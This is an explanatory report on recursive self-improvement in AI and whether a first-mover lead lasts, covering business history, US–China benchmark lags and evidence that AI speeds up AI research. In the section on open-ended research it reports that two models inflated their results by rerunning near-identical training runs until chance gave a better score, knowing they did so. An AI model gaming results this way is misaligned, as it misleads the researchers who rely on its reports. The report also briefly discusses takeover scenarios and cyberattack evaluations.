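# Recursive self-improvement in AI and the durability of first-mover advantage

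## Why self-improving AI might make an early lead last

Recursive self-improvement in artificial intelligence (AI) is a process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build even better ones. First-mover advantage is the benefit a company or country gets from being first with a technology. This benefit may or may not last. In his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that because AI systems can eventually help make even smarter ones, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage".

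Amodei offered this as a possibility that depended on certain conditions. He was defending American export controls on AI chips, about a week after the Chinese company DeepSeek had released R1, a model that reasons step by step before it answers. He expected that AI better than almost all humans at almost everything would need millions of chips and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. If China could get that many chips, both it and the United States would have such systems. If it could not, the United States and its allies would have them alone, at least for a while, and he thought this lead might last. His claim therefore depends on both a rival's shortage of computing power and AI that speeds up AI research.

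The same essay contains evidence that leads in AI are short. Amodei judged that DeepSeek's earlier model, V3, came close to American models seven to ten months older and cost much less. R1 then roughly matched o1, the reasoning model from the American company OpenAI. He attributed the match partly to timing. Training models to reason was new and small sums still bought large gains, so several companies could reach similar results. He expected this period to end quickly as everyone spent more.

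### From coding assistant to automated laboratory

People use the term recursive self-improvement inconsistently. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) notes that some writers apply it to any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which includes almost everything humans have invented. Others reserve it for a technology that has fully automated its own improvement. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) uses the narrow sense, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. The company wrote that this had not yet been achieved.

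For judging a lead, the stages before that endpoint matter at least as much as the endpoint itself. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of the research, recounts the stages as Anthropic defines them. Until 2023 humans wrote all the code. Then chatbots helped them write it, followed by agents, programs that carry out coding tasks on their own. Agents now hand work to other agents. In the last stage, agents would design and train the next model. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described that stage in Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) as one where each version of Claude, the company's model, could build the next without human involvement. A month earlier, in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he had put the chance that an AI fully trains its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%. Clark sees more of this work than outsiders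 do, but his company has a commercial stake in it.

AI agents already tune training code, write low-level programs for AI chips, run experiments and draft papers, but this does not necessarily make AI research recursive. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) notes that such work makes the products of research more efficient without making the research process more efficient. Improvement becomes recursive only when agents improve the process too. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives a similar test, in which the gains from one cycle must add to the capacity for the next. A whole organisation of people, agents, automated tests and computers can meet this test, even if no single program rewrites its own code.

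Even partial automation of AI development raises the question of whether an early lead would last. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, argues that the effects would be largest with full automation but that weaker forms count as well. Its example is AI that selects or writes better training data for the next generation of models, which it says is plausibly happening already.

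Suppose the leading AI lab's models make its researchers 50% more productive, while a follower's weaker models add only 20%. With equal staff and chips, the leader gets 25% more research done in a year (1.5 divided by 1.2), even though neither lab is close to automating its research. This advantage grows if the extra research makes the leader's next models better by a wide enough margin, but shrinks if each further improvement is harder to find or the follower can copy most of what the leader discovers.

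None of this requires self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps speeding up even after the numbers of researchers and chips stop growing. A lead might widen even without recursive self-improvement, through the economic feedback that RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) examines.

### What being first has been worth

Business strategists have argued about early leads for half a century. In the 1970s and early 1980s the usual advice was simply to get to market first. Montgomery and Lieberman (1988), in *First Movers Advantages*, reviewed the theory and the evidence behind that advice and found three main ways in which a pioneer can profit:

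- **Technological leadership.** The pioneer's costs fall as it gains experience (the "learning curve"), or it wins a patent or a research race.
- **Early capture of scarce assets.** The pioneer secures physical resources or other inputs before rivals can.
- **Switching costs.** Customers who have settled on the pioneer's product would have to spend money or effort to leave it.

They also list four disadvantages of moving first. Followers can free-ride on the pioneer's spending, and they can wait until someone else has found out what works and what sells. A shift in technology may open a new way into the market. Inertia may also make the pioneer slow to change.

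DeepSeek's R1 illustrates the first two disadvantages well. OpenAI's preview of o1, released in September 2024, showed that training a model to reason at length worked. DeepSeek still had to do the engineering, but it knew the approach was sound, and it had a comparable model out by the following January.

Amodei's argument falls under technological leadership, but it differs from the usual case because an AI model can help to design its successor. Operators of a chemical plant learn to run it more cheaply, but the chemicals they make don't help them design the next plant. If AI models help a lot with this work, experience is worth more to an AI leader than it was to the pioneers in Montgomery and Lieberman's review. The four disadvantages of moving first still apply, though, and a follower that free-rides on published methods also gains from research that the leader's AI did.

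Who profits from an invention depends on more than who made it. Teece's *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revised version of a 1986 paper, begins with the CAT scanner, which takes cross-sectional X-ray pictures of the body. Teece ranks it as the greatest advance in radiology since the discovery of X-rays. The British company EMI developed the scanner and introduced it in the United States in 1973. Within six years EMI had lost the market lead to later entrants, and by the eighth year it had left the business.

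Teece explained such cases with two main variables. One is how easily others can copy the invention, which he called the appropriability regime. The regime is tight for the formula of Coca-Cola syrup, which the company can keep secret while selling the drink, and loose for the simplex algorithm, a mathematical procedure that anyone who reads it can use. Know-how that people can write down is easier to copy than know-how that they have to demonstrate in person. The other variable is who owns the complementary assets, meaning the manufacturing, distribution, service and related technology needed to turn an invention into sales. When copying is easy, the profits tend to go to whoever owns those assets, especially if they are specialised to the product and hard to assemble quickly.

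Timing also matters in this account, because companies early in an industry's life compete with quite different designs, and the best first design often turns out to be wrong. De Havilland's Comet jet airliner entered commercial service years before Boeing's 707, but the company had committed to a flawed design and could not switch to the one that won.

Teece returned to the framework in *Profiting from innovation in the digital economy* (2018) and called AI an "enabling technology", one that keeps improving and makes other inventions easier. Pioneers of such technologies typically keep only a tiny fraction of the value they create, because so much of it spills over to others. Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj applied the 1986 version to generative AI in *Old Moats for New Models* and still expected market concentration. They doubted that secrecy or intellectual property could keep new firms out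 for long, but thought that control of complementary assets such as computing power and private data would. Together, the two papers suggest that the durable position may belong to a large incumbent that owns these assets, even if it didn't invent the technology or doesn't have the best model at a given moment.

Earlier studies suggested that pioneers often kept their lead, but they relied largely on databases of surviving firms that classified themselves. In one of these databases, 52% of the businesses called themselves pioneers. Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, instead used articles and books written while each market was forming. They defined the pioneer as the first firm to sell in a new product category, and they included firms that had failed. In the 36 categories for which they had full data, 47% of pioneers had failed and only 11% still led. In the 16 categories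 that began after the Second World War, pioneers led for a median of five years. The average was twelve years because a few pioneers led for much longer.

The firms that led during a market's early growth did much better than the pioneers. On average, they had entered 13 years after the pioneer. More than half were still leading, and only 8% had failed. An AI company that is ahead today may resemble these early leaders more than it resembles the pioneers, so the 11% is a poor estimate of the odds that an AI lead survives. The sample also consists largely of consumer products, from video recorders to chewing gum, and tracks brands and market shares, so it provides little evidence about technical capability or about countries.

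The evidence on technological change applies better to AI. Golder and Tellis found that 67% of pioneers in durable goods had failed, against 28% in nondurable goods, and attributed the difference to faster technological change in durables. *Deconstructing the Pioneer's Advantage* reports lower market shares and more failures among pioneers where "vintage effects" are strong, meaning that later entrants can build with better technology. UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs* describes a 2016 study of European mobile operators in which the pioneers of second-generation networks had advantages in market share and profit but lost both when the third generation arrived.

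AI is changing faster than any of these markets did, which, judging by the historical record, is bad for the leader. The argument for a lasting lead has to be that AI breaks this pattern because the leader's own systems produce much of the change. A mobile operator in the 1990s could not use its second-generation network to invent the third generation. If an AI leader can use its current systems to develop the next ones, and can keep the results to itself for long enough, rapid change might work in its favour. Research that leaks within a few months helps the follower about as much as it helps the leader.

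### The idea of an intelligence explosion

The AI version of the argument is older than the management literature. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good reasoned that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design better machines than itself, and that "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, extended the argument in 2001 and 2008 and popularised the term recursive self-improvement. Cunningham and colleagues trace this history and think Good was too sure. Machines that can do all AI research may still fail to set off an explosion if ideas become harder to find, or if the self-improvement loop stalls for lack of an input such as chips or data. Genewein and colleagues add that growth in finite systems usually bends into an S-shaped curve, and that nobody knows where the bend would come for automated AI research. This matters for a race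 because a leader that reaches the flat part of the curve first gives the follower time to catch up.

Good's argument was about machines in general, not which builder would come out ahead. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered whether a single project might gain a "decisive strategic advantage" by going through an intelligence explosion first. He used the phrase to mean a level of technological and other superiority sufficient for complete world domination.

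Readers raised objections almost at once, many of them in an online reading group run by the researcher Katja Grace. In KatjaGrace (2014), *Superintelligence 7*, Grace observed that before "crossover", when an AI system starts contributing more to its own improvement than the outside world does, most of the progress comes from everyone else, who are then presumably improving at a similar speed. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued that a project with a billion-dollar budget that became 10,000 times more productive would still account for only a modest fraction of world output, and at 1,000 times it would be smaller than the world's militaries. He agreed with Bostrom that very fast change could produce a decisive advantage, especially if it took most of the world by surprise, but he saw little reason to treat AI differently from other technologies without such speed.

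Parts of that exchange are now out of date. Amodei was already writing of tens of billions of dollars for chips, and a project of that size would need to become a few hundred times more productive, not 10,000 times, to reach the same scale. But surprise is now harder to imagine, because company founders are giving reporters dates for automating their own research. World domination is also a much higher bar than the one in Amodei's sentence, since a company or country could hold a durable advantage for a decade without coming close to it.

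Judging how long a particular lead will last takes estimates of four things:

- **The size of the lead.** This can mean time, the months until the follower reaches the leader's present level, or capability, the difference between their systems at the same moment. When progress speeds up, the same number of months covers a larger difference in capability.
- **The strength of the feedback.** How much does a given improvement in today's models add to the next generation? The answer has to allow for work that AI cannot yet do and for experiments that have to wait for chips.
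- **The catch-up rate.** This is the share of the capability gap that closes each year through copying, spillovers and the follower's own work. Strong feedback can still leave a short lead if this rate is high.
- **Access to capital and data.** A leader may be able to buy computing power or collect data that a follower cannot get. A follower with a richer parent company or a larger home market may have the better access of the two.

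## Measuring how far ahead the leader is

How long an AI lead lasts depends first on whether the lead belongs to a model or a company. Epoch AI, a research group, combines scores from many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into a scale of general capability called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). OpenAI's GPT-4 topped the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that first place has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, with a median stay of about seven weeks. Some of those changes only replaced one OpenAI model with another (o3-pro followed o3, for example), so companies have led for somewhat longer than single models.

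The leading company keeps changing, but the United States has stayed ahead of other countries for years. Epoch AI found that every model that topped the index from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American. The three highest scorers when GPT-6 Astra came out in 2026 were American too. A government official planning export controls therefore needs to know how far ahead the country is, whereas an investor in one AI company needs to know that company's lead over its rivals.

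People also compare closed models, available only through the developer's service, with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. This comparison overlaps heavily with the one between countries, because nearly all leading Chinese models have had open weights while the best American ones are closed. The overlap may not last. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, notes that Chinese labs seem to be keeping their best models to themselves.

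A lead can be in capability, computing power, users or revenue. Anthropic's paper treats model intelligence as the most important front but concedes that China could make up for weaker models by adopting them faster and selling them more widely. The gap between the US and China is much wider in chips than in models.

Even when only capability is measured, the leader depends on the task. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) showed that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the ECI, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164, but that Fable led by 167 to 164 on software engineering alone. In November, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) likewise ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from eleven fields but judged it bad at software engineering. For recursive self-improvement, skill at engineering and research probably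 matters more than the overall score.

A lead can be measured in months or in ECI points, and the conversion depends on how fast the frontier is moving. Epoch AI estimates that the top ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a seven-month lead equals about 8 points. At 6 points a year, the rate for models that don't reason before answering, the same lead would equal 3.5 points. Points are harder to picture than months, but they are closer to what a leader can do that a follower can't.

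### Counting the months

The basic method has three steps:

1. Take a leading model's score and its release date.
2. Find the follower's first model to reach that score.
3. Count the months between the two dates.

OpenAI released GPT-5, which Epoch AI scores at 150.0, on 7 August 2025. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, which scores 151.6, on 20 April 2026, 256 days (a little over eight months) later. The gap is slightly shorter if scores within one point of each other count as equal, as they do in Epoch's comparison of the US and China. By that rule, Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus, at 149.1, matched GPT-5 on 31 March, after slightly less than eight months.

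This method works only once the follower has caught up. To estimate the gap on any given day, Epoch takes the best Chinese model available that day and measures how long it has been since the leading American model was no better. On the day Kimi K2.6 was released, the gap was only five months. Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro, which scores 153.5, had moved the American frontier clearly past Kimi's level on 18 November 2025.

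Moonshot matched GPT-5 eight months after its release, but was then only five months behind the American frontier, which had hardly moved in the first three of those months. Both figures are correct, so anyone who quotes a lag should say whether they counted from the matched model's release or from when the frontier moved past it.

The gap in points can also change sharply when the backward count in months barely moves. On 20 April the best American model, GPT-5.4 Pro, was 6.1 points ahead of Kimi K2.6. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro and the gap rose to 7.8 points, while the backward count grew by only three days. The scores are also uncertain. Epoch's confidence interval is 146 to 158 for GPT-5 and 148 to 159 for Kimi K2.6, so a lag based on a single pair of models is rough, and an average over many days is more reliable.

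### The latest estimates

Several groups have measured the lag since late 2025. Epoch compared open and closed models under a generous rule, counting an open model as caught up once a statistical test could no longer show that the older closed model was better. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks, including two that developers could not have trained on. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, published an estimate that Tom's Hardware reported in *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

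| Source | Who trails whom | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese models behind American | 2023 to December 2025 | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight models behind closed | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months, or about 7 points |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight models behind closed | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 8 points |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro behind American models | April 2026 | About 8 months |
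| Tom's Hardware (Mozilla's estimate) | Chinese open-weight models behind American | September 2026 | 4 months |

The estimates of the lag in spring 2026 are closer than they look, and six to eight months is a fair reading. Epoch's estimate of four months rises to six if the open model has to score strictly higher than the closed one. Its gap of 8 points, at 14 points a year, equals about seven months, which is close to CAISI's estimate of eight. It is less clear whether the lag is growing or shrinking. Epoch's open–closed lag grew slightly, but the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) put open models four to seven months behind, down from six to ten at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder.

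Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3, cast doubt on these figures. Announced on 16 July 2026, it beat the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI in one evaluator's tests of front-end coding, which covers the parts of a website that users see. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that American officials had until then taken comfort in estimates of a six-to-twelve-month lead. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argued that China had caught up. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* put the remaining gap at a couple of weeks.

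Tests of hacking skill gave a very different result. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed 17 steps of a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, on average, while the best American models completed 28.5. In another test, which used 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, the best American models turned about 20 of the flaws into attacks that could run any code the attacker chose, while Kimi K3 turned none into such attacks. The American lead may be a matter of weeks in building web pages, but it is far longer in hacking.

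The lag may have grown since. By late November Z.AI, another Chinese developer, had fallen behind schedule on its next flagship model, partly because American companies had become better at blocking distillation (training a model on another model's outputs). The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites people familiar with the matter, who also said that Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost access to computing power abroad. On the backward count, each month without a better Chinese model adds a month to the lag.

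An accurate estimate of the lag can still be a poor guide to the future. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, published on 1 December 2026, tilmanr and Schaeffer distinguish between the capabilities that Chinese labs build with their own chips, talent and data and those they derive from the United States. They would rather ask how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down. A follower that depends heavily on the leader's models may stay six months behind for years and still be unable to overtake. Anthropic makes a related argument in its paper. It describes the American lead in May 2026 as "at least several months" and suggests that tighter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic competes with the companies that those measures would hold back.

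### How the measurement goes wrong

Developers choose which results to publish. On the benchmarks DeepSeek reported, V4 Pro looked about as good as American models released two months earlier. On tests that CAISI had committed to before seeing any results, it performed like GPT-5, which was eight months old. According to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), Kimi K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of Moonshot's 35 published benchmarks and Claude Fable 5 on 12. On an outside index, it came third, behind both. Epoch notes that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private tests, plausibly because open-weight developers tune harder for the public ones. Epoch's own estimate of the lag is therefore probably too short.

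Easy tests also hide gaps, and CAISI's statistical model shows why. The method, borrowed from exam research, gives each AI model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The probability of success is σ(θ − δ), where σ is an S-shaped curve that flattens out near 0% and 100%. On CAISI's scale, a 200-point lead triples the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro 800, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 12.5 times as high. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed 93% of the time. On one that V4 Pro solves 97% of the time, the same lead in ability should raise GPT-5.5's success rate only to 99.8%.

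CAISI's results follow this pattern. GPT-5.5 and V4 Pro scored within three percentage points of each other on each of three mathematics competitions. But on a private test of translating programs between programming languages, GPT-5.5 scored 78% and V4 Pro 44%. More tests are reaching their ceilings. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and 100% on ExploitBench, the test built on the Chrome flaws. Because the leader can't score any higher on ExploitBench, followers can now close the measured gap there even if the leader keeps improving.

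Percentage gaps are even harder to interpret. Bloomberg Intelligence found that Chinese models trailed US models by 6% in June 2026, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3%. A percentage depends on where the scale starts, so a small one can still represent a large gap. Epoch's 8-point gap, for example, is only about 5% of the leader's score but represents more than half a year of progress.

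A high score also doesn't guarantee useful work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the ECI, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

The best models may not be public, which is the most serious problem in judging a lead in self-improving AI. Epoch can score only models with enough public results, and it warns that leading labs do not always release their strongest ones. In April 2026 Anthropic gave only selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, which can find software vulnerabilities on its own. Axios reported on 24 November 2026 that both Anthropic and OpenAI held models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed the strongest could be released safely.

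Suppose a follower's public models are six months behind the leader's. If the follower releases its models immediately, while the leader's internal models are three months ahead of its public ones, the real lag is nine months. If the follower also holds models back, the real lag is shorter. Internal models matter most here because a lab can use them for research long before outsiders can test them.

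### Two early leads, checked against the record

In 2023 TechCrunch reported on a document for investors in which Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch. So far, no single company has pulled away. Google took first place on the ECI in November 2025 with Gemini 3 Pro, lost it to OpenAI in December by a fraction of a point, regained it in February 2026 and lost it again in March. GPT-6 Astra later led Fable 5.1 by two points, equivalent to less than two months of progress.

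The prediction was about a group of companies, though, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all stayed near the top. Meta is the best evidence that the group isn't closed. Its Llama 4 Maverick was 11 points behind the leader in April 2025, and a year later its Muse Spark was less than 3 points behind. So the models of 2025 did not put their makers out of reach in 2026. But the document was about the generations after 2026, so models released in 2027 and later will be a fairer test. Unreleased models might also already have a larger lead than the public scores show.

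OpenAI's commercial lead has lasted much longer than its technical one. It released ChatGPT in November 2022, and in September 2026 it reported 1.2 billion weekly users. Alphabet, Google's parent company, said a month later that the Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users. ChatGPT's lead is probably larger than the difference between these figures, because someone who opens an app once a month counts in Google's figure but usually not in OpenAI's. Both services had grown by roughly half in a year, so Google was not obviously catching up.

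Revenue is harder to compare because OpenAI and Anthropic count sales through partners differently. Fortune, citing The Wall Street Journal, put OpenAI's annualised revenue at about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, roughly the same as two months earlier. Axios found that a widely reported September figure of $70 billion had counted partner sales in full, as Anthropic does. Comparing the lower figure with Anthropic's revenue would therefore make OpenAI look weaker than it is, since the accounting method alone changes OpenAI's total by $20 billion.

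OpenAI has kept the largest audience for four years despite repeatedly losing first place on the ECI, so people evidently don't switch each time a better model appears. Its lead is still shorter than the five-year median for pioneers in the postwar markets that Golder and Tellis studied.

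## Estimating how much AI already speeds up AI research

A leading model helps its developer stay ahead only if it speeds up the developer's research. The speedup is how fast a lab's models improve now divided by how fast they would improve if the same staff had the same chips but no help from AI. For Anthropic, the lab with the most public evidence, this ratio was probably around 1.5 in autumn 2026, and plausibly anywhere from 1.2 to 2. The much larger numbers people also quote, such as 8 or 52, measure something else.

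| Evidence | What it measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Counts of code or AI use | How much work people hand to AI | Much of the extra output may be worth little |
| Staff surveys | How much faster people think they work | People misjudge their own speed |
| Controlled trials | Time spent on tasks with and without AI | Developers hold back tasks they don't want to do by hand |
| Benchmarks of research tasks | Skill at raising a score | A human has to choose the score |
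| Whole projects done by agents | Whether AI can do research alone | Agents that fail alone may still help people a lot |
| Progress of a lab's models | The speed of the whole lab | AI is only one possible cause of a change |

### Code counts and staff surveys

The most detailed figures from inside a lab come from Marina Favaro and Jack Clark's June 2026 paper for Anthropic. By May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

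Neither figure measures research progress. Claude could write all the code without saving any time if engineers spent as long instructing it and checking its work as they once spent writing code themselves. Counting lines of code also ignores quality, and Anthropic calls the eightfold rise "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity.

Some of the extra code is work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a human would have needed four years. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic would hardly have given an engineer four years to make them, so Claude didn't save the company four years of work.

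Newer counts have similar problems. In September Anthropic announced that Claude was "leading" 26% of its model research and development. According to ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), "leading" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt, under human supervision. By OpenAI's count, reported by The Decoder, token output per researcher more than doubled with GPT-5.6. (Tokens are the chunks of text that a model reads and writes.) Token output measures how much people use AI, and it would also rise if they used it wastefully.

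Surveys are at least a direct way to ask researchers how much more they produce with AI. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. The question covered only projects they would have worked on anyway, so it left out work like the 800 fixes. Anthropic still expected the true gain to be somewhat lower, since many respondents may not have thought hard about the biases in their answers.

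METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, is more sceptical. In a review of an earlier Anthropic staff survey, METR (2026) found that the results provided little evidence about risk because of the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them. METR's own survey asked separately about speed and value. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but METR (2026) put the median increase in the value of their work at only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. METR had expected such a gap because someone who can suddenly do three times as many tasks was probably already doing the most valuable ones.

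### Timing developers with and without AI

METR's 2025 trial is the best reason to distrust these surveys. Sixteen experienced open-source developers worked through 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI on each one. With the tools of early 2025, they took 19% longer when AI was allowed. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%.

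Part of the explanation may be that the code needed a lot of fixing. When METR (2025) ran an agent on a small set of the same tasks, its code often passed all the automatic tests but very rarely passed a manual review.

Models have improved a great deal since then, and later data in METR's February 2026 progress report suggest that they now speed developers up. By then, however, the trial method had become less reliable. METR (2026) found that developers expected so much from AI that its follow-up trial was missing some of the most eager users, as well as tasks on which AI would have helped most. A pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour may have made this worse. METR therefore considers its newer estimate a likely lower bound. No comparable trial exists for the models of late 2026, and even a perfect one would have measured software development, which is only part of AI research.

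### AlphaEvolve and other tasks with a score

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (Novikov et al., 2025) is a good example of AI improving the process that produces AI. An engineer supplies a working program and an automatic way to score it. Gemini proposes changes to the program. AlphaEvolve runs and scores each version, then puts the best ones in the prompts for the next round.

Google used AlphaEvolve on several parts of its own computing:

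- **Kernels**, the low-level programs that carry out a model's calculations on a chip. AlphaEvolve found a better way to split up large matrix multiplications, which made an important Gemini kernel 23% faster. It also sped up a kernel for attention, another basic operation in language models, by up to 32.5%.
- **Training time.** The faster matrix kernel cut Gemini's total training time by 1%.
- **Data centres.** A new rule for assigning jobs to machines recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources.

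The first two results show how a large speedup on one task can produce a much smaller speedup overall. A kernel that runs 1.23 times as fast takes 19% less time. If this reduced total training time by only 1%, the kernel must have accounted for about 5% of the original training time.

Gemini thus helped to train later versions of Gemini, which is recursive self-improvement in the broad sense. But a 1% saving adds very little to the next round. Novikov and colleagues called the gains moderate and said the feedback took months. The saving in engineers' time may matter more, since AlphaEvolve cut the work of tuning a kernel from months to days.

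Later models have done far better on tasks of this type. With each release, Anthropic gives Claude some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code run about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Mythos Preview made it run about 52 times as fast. A skilled human would need four to eight hours to make it run 4 times as fast.

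The 52-fold speedup is impressive compared with what earlier models and people achieved. A real training run is unlikely to see a similar gain, because the speedup depends on how inefficient the starting code is. Google's engineers had already tuned the kernels that AlphaEvolve worked on, so there was much less room for improvement.

Other tests show the same rapid improvement. In PostTrainBench, agents try to improve a small language model through further training. Clark reports in *LLMs training other LLMs* that scores rose from 9.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 23.2% for Opus 4.6 within about six months. Prime Intellect, an AI company, ran 153 autonomous attempts by 18 models at a contest to train a small language model quickly. Some of the agents beat the contest's human baseline, but the company was unsure whether methods from such a contest would work for training large models.

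AI capabilities are becoming harder to measure with existing tests. METR estimates the length of software tasks, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. This rose from about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6 two years later. Mythos Preview managed at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR could measure with its tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the skills relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

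### Research without a score to raise

Researchers also have to decide what to study, which results to believe and when to give up on an idea. Anthropic published an experiment that partly tests whether AI can do this work. It asked a group of Claude agents to study how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, which is a problem in AI safety. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents closed 97% over 800 hours of combined work, at a computing cost of about $18,000.

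The agents designed all the experiments, but humans chose the problem and wrote the scoring rule. The agents worked for perhaps ten times as many hours as the two researchers. The agents' method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on research questions without a scoring rule. They gave the central question of each of two unpublished papers to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model credit and further credit for chips. The original authors graded the results as they would conference submissions. One result got 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

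The agents did all the engineering without help, but their judgement failed. They started with ideas close to the human authors' but dropped the most ambitious ones within ten hours, after testing them on small or artificial datasets. When AI reviewers criticised the research design, the agents added caveats to their findings and carried on. Both agents finished with more than half of their model credit unspent. GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's own software, made nearly all the same mistakes on one of the questions.

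Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew an AI had written what they were reading. They may also have preferred their own approach. Still, scores this low are hard to explain by bias alone.

Epoch AI's October 2026 test avoids the problem of human graders. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a training method that would beat a strong existing one, and gave each 3,000 hours of chip time. They compared the results with a human-designed method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither AI had seen the recent paper describing that method. Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15% after adjusting for how much it slowed training. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

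Both models also inflated their results by repeating almost identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their reasoning shows that they knew it. A lab using such agents would have to check everything they reported, which would take up some of the time they saved.

GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 came out before Epoch finished. Astra got the highest score, but the paper was probably in its training data and the basis for its method. Neither model fully matched the original result, so carrying out a known idea was still difficult, although Owen and Bye note that recent models do far better than those of a year earlier.

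Anthropic has tried to measure research judgement more directly. It collected 129 moments from real work sessions in which a researcher had taken a wrong turn. It showed Claude each session up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model or the human had made the better choice. It preferred Opus 4.5's choice to the human's 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time.

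These were moments when the human was easy to beat. On a separate set of 127 moments where the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20% of the time. If researchers chose well three times out of four, Mythos Preview would have the better idea about 31% of the time (a quarter of 64% plus three quarters of 20%). It would be useful to consult, but researchers would do worse if they let it decide everything. The improvement from 51% to 64% in about five months is better evidence than either number alone.

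### From faster tasks to faster research

AI can do some parts of research much faster than people, while other parts have hardly changed. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the effect on the whole. If AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times faster and the rest stays the same, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

If AI makes 70% of a 100-hour project ten times faster, those 70 hours shrink to 7, but the other 30 remain. The project then takes 37 hours, a speed-up of about 2.7 times. Even if AI cut the 70 hours to zero, the speed-up would be only about 3.3 times.

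The formula also provides a check on the survey. For staff to produce four times as much, AI would have to make about 83% of their work ten times faster. That is a large share, given how much judgement the agents in the tests above lacked. Anthropic already sees the bottlenecks the law predicts. Its engineers now produce code faster than people can review it, and its staff have more new ideas than the company can pursue.

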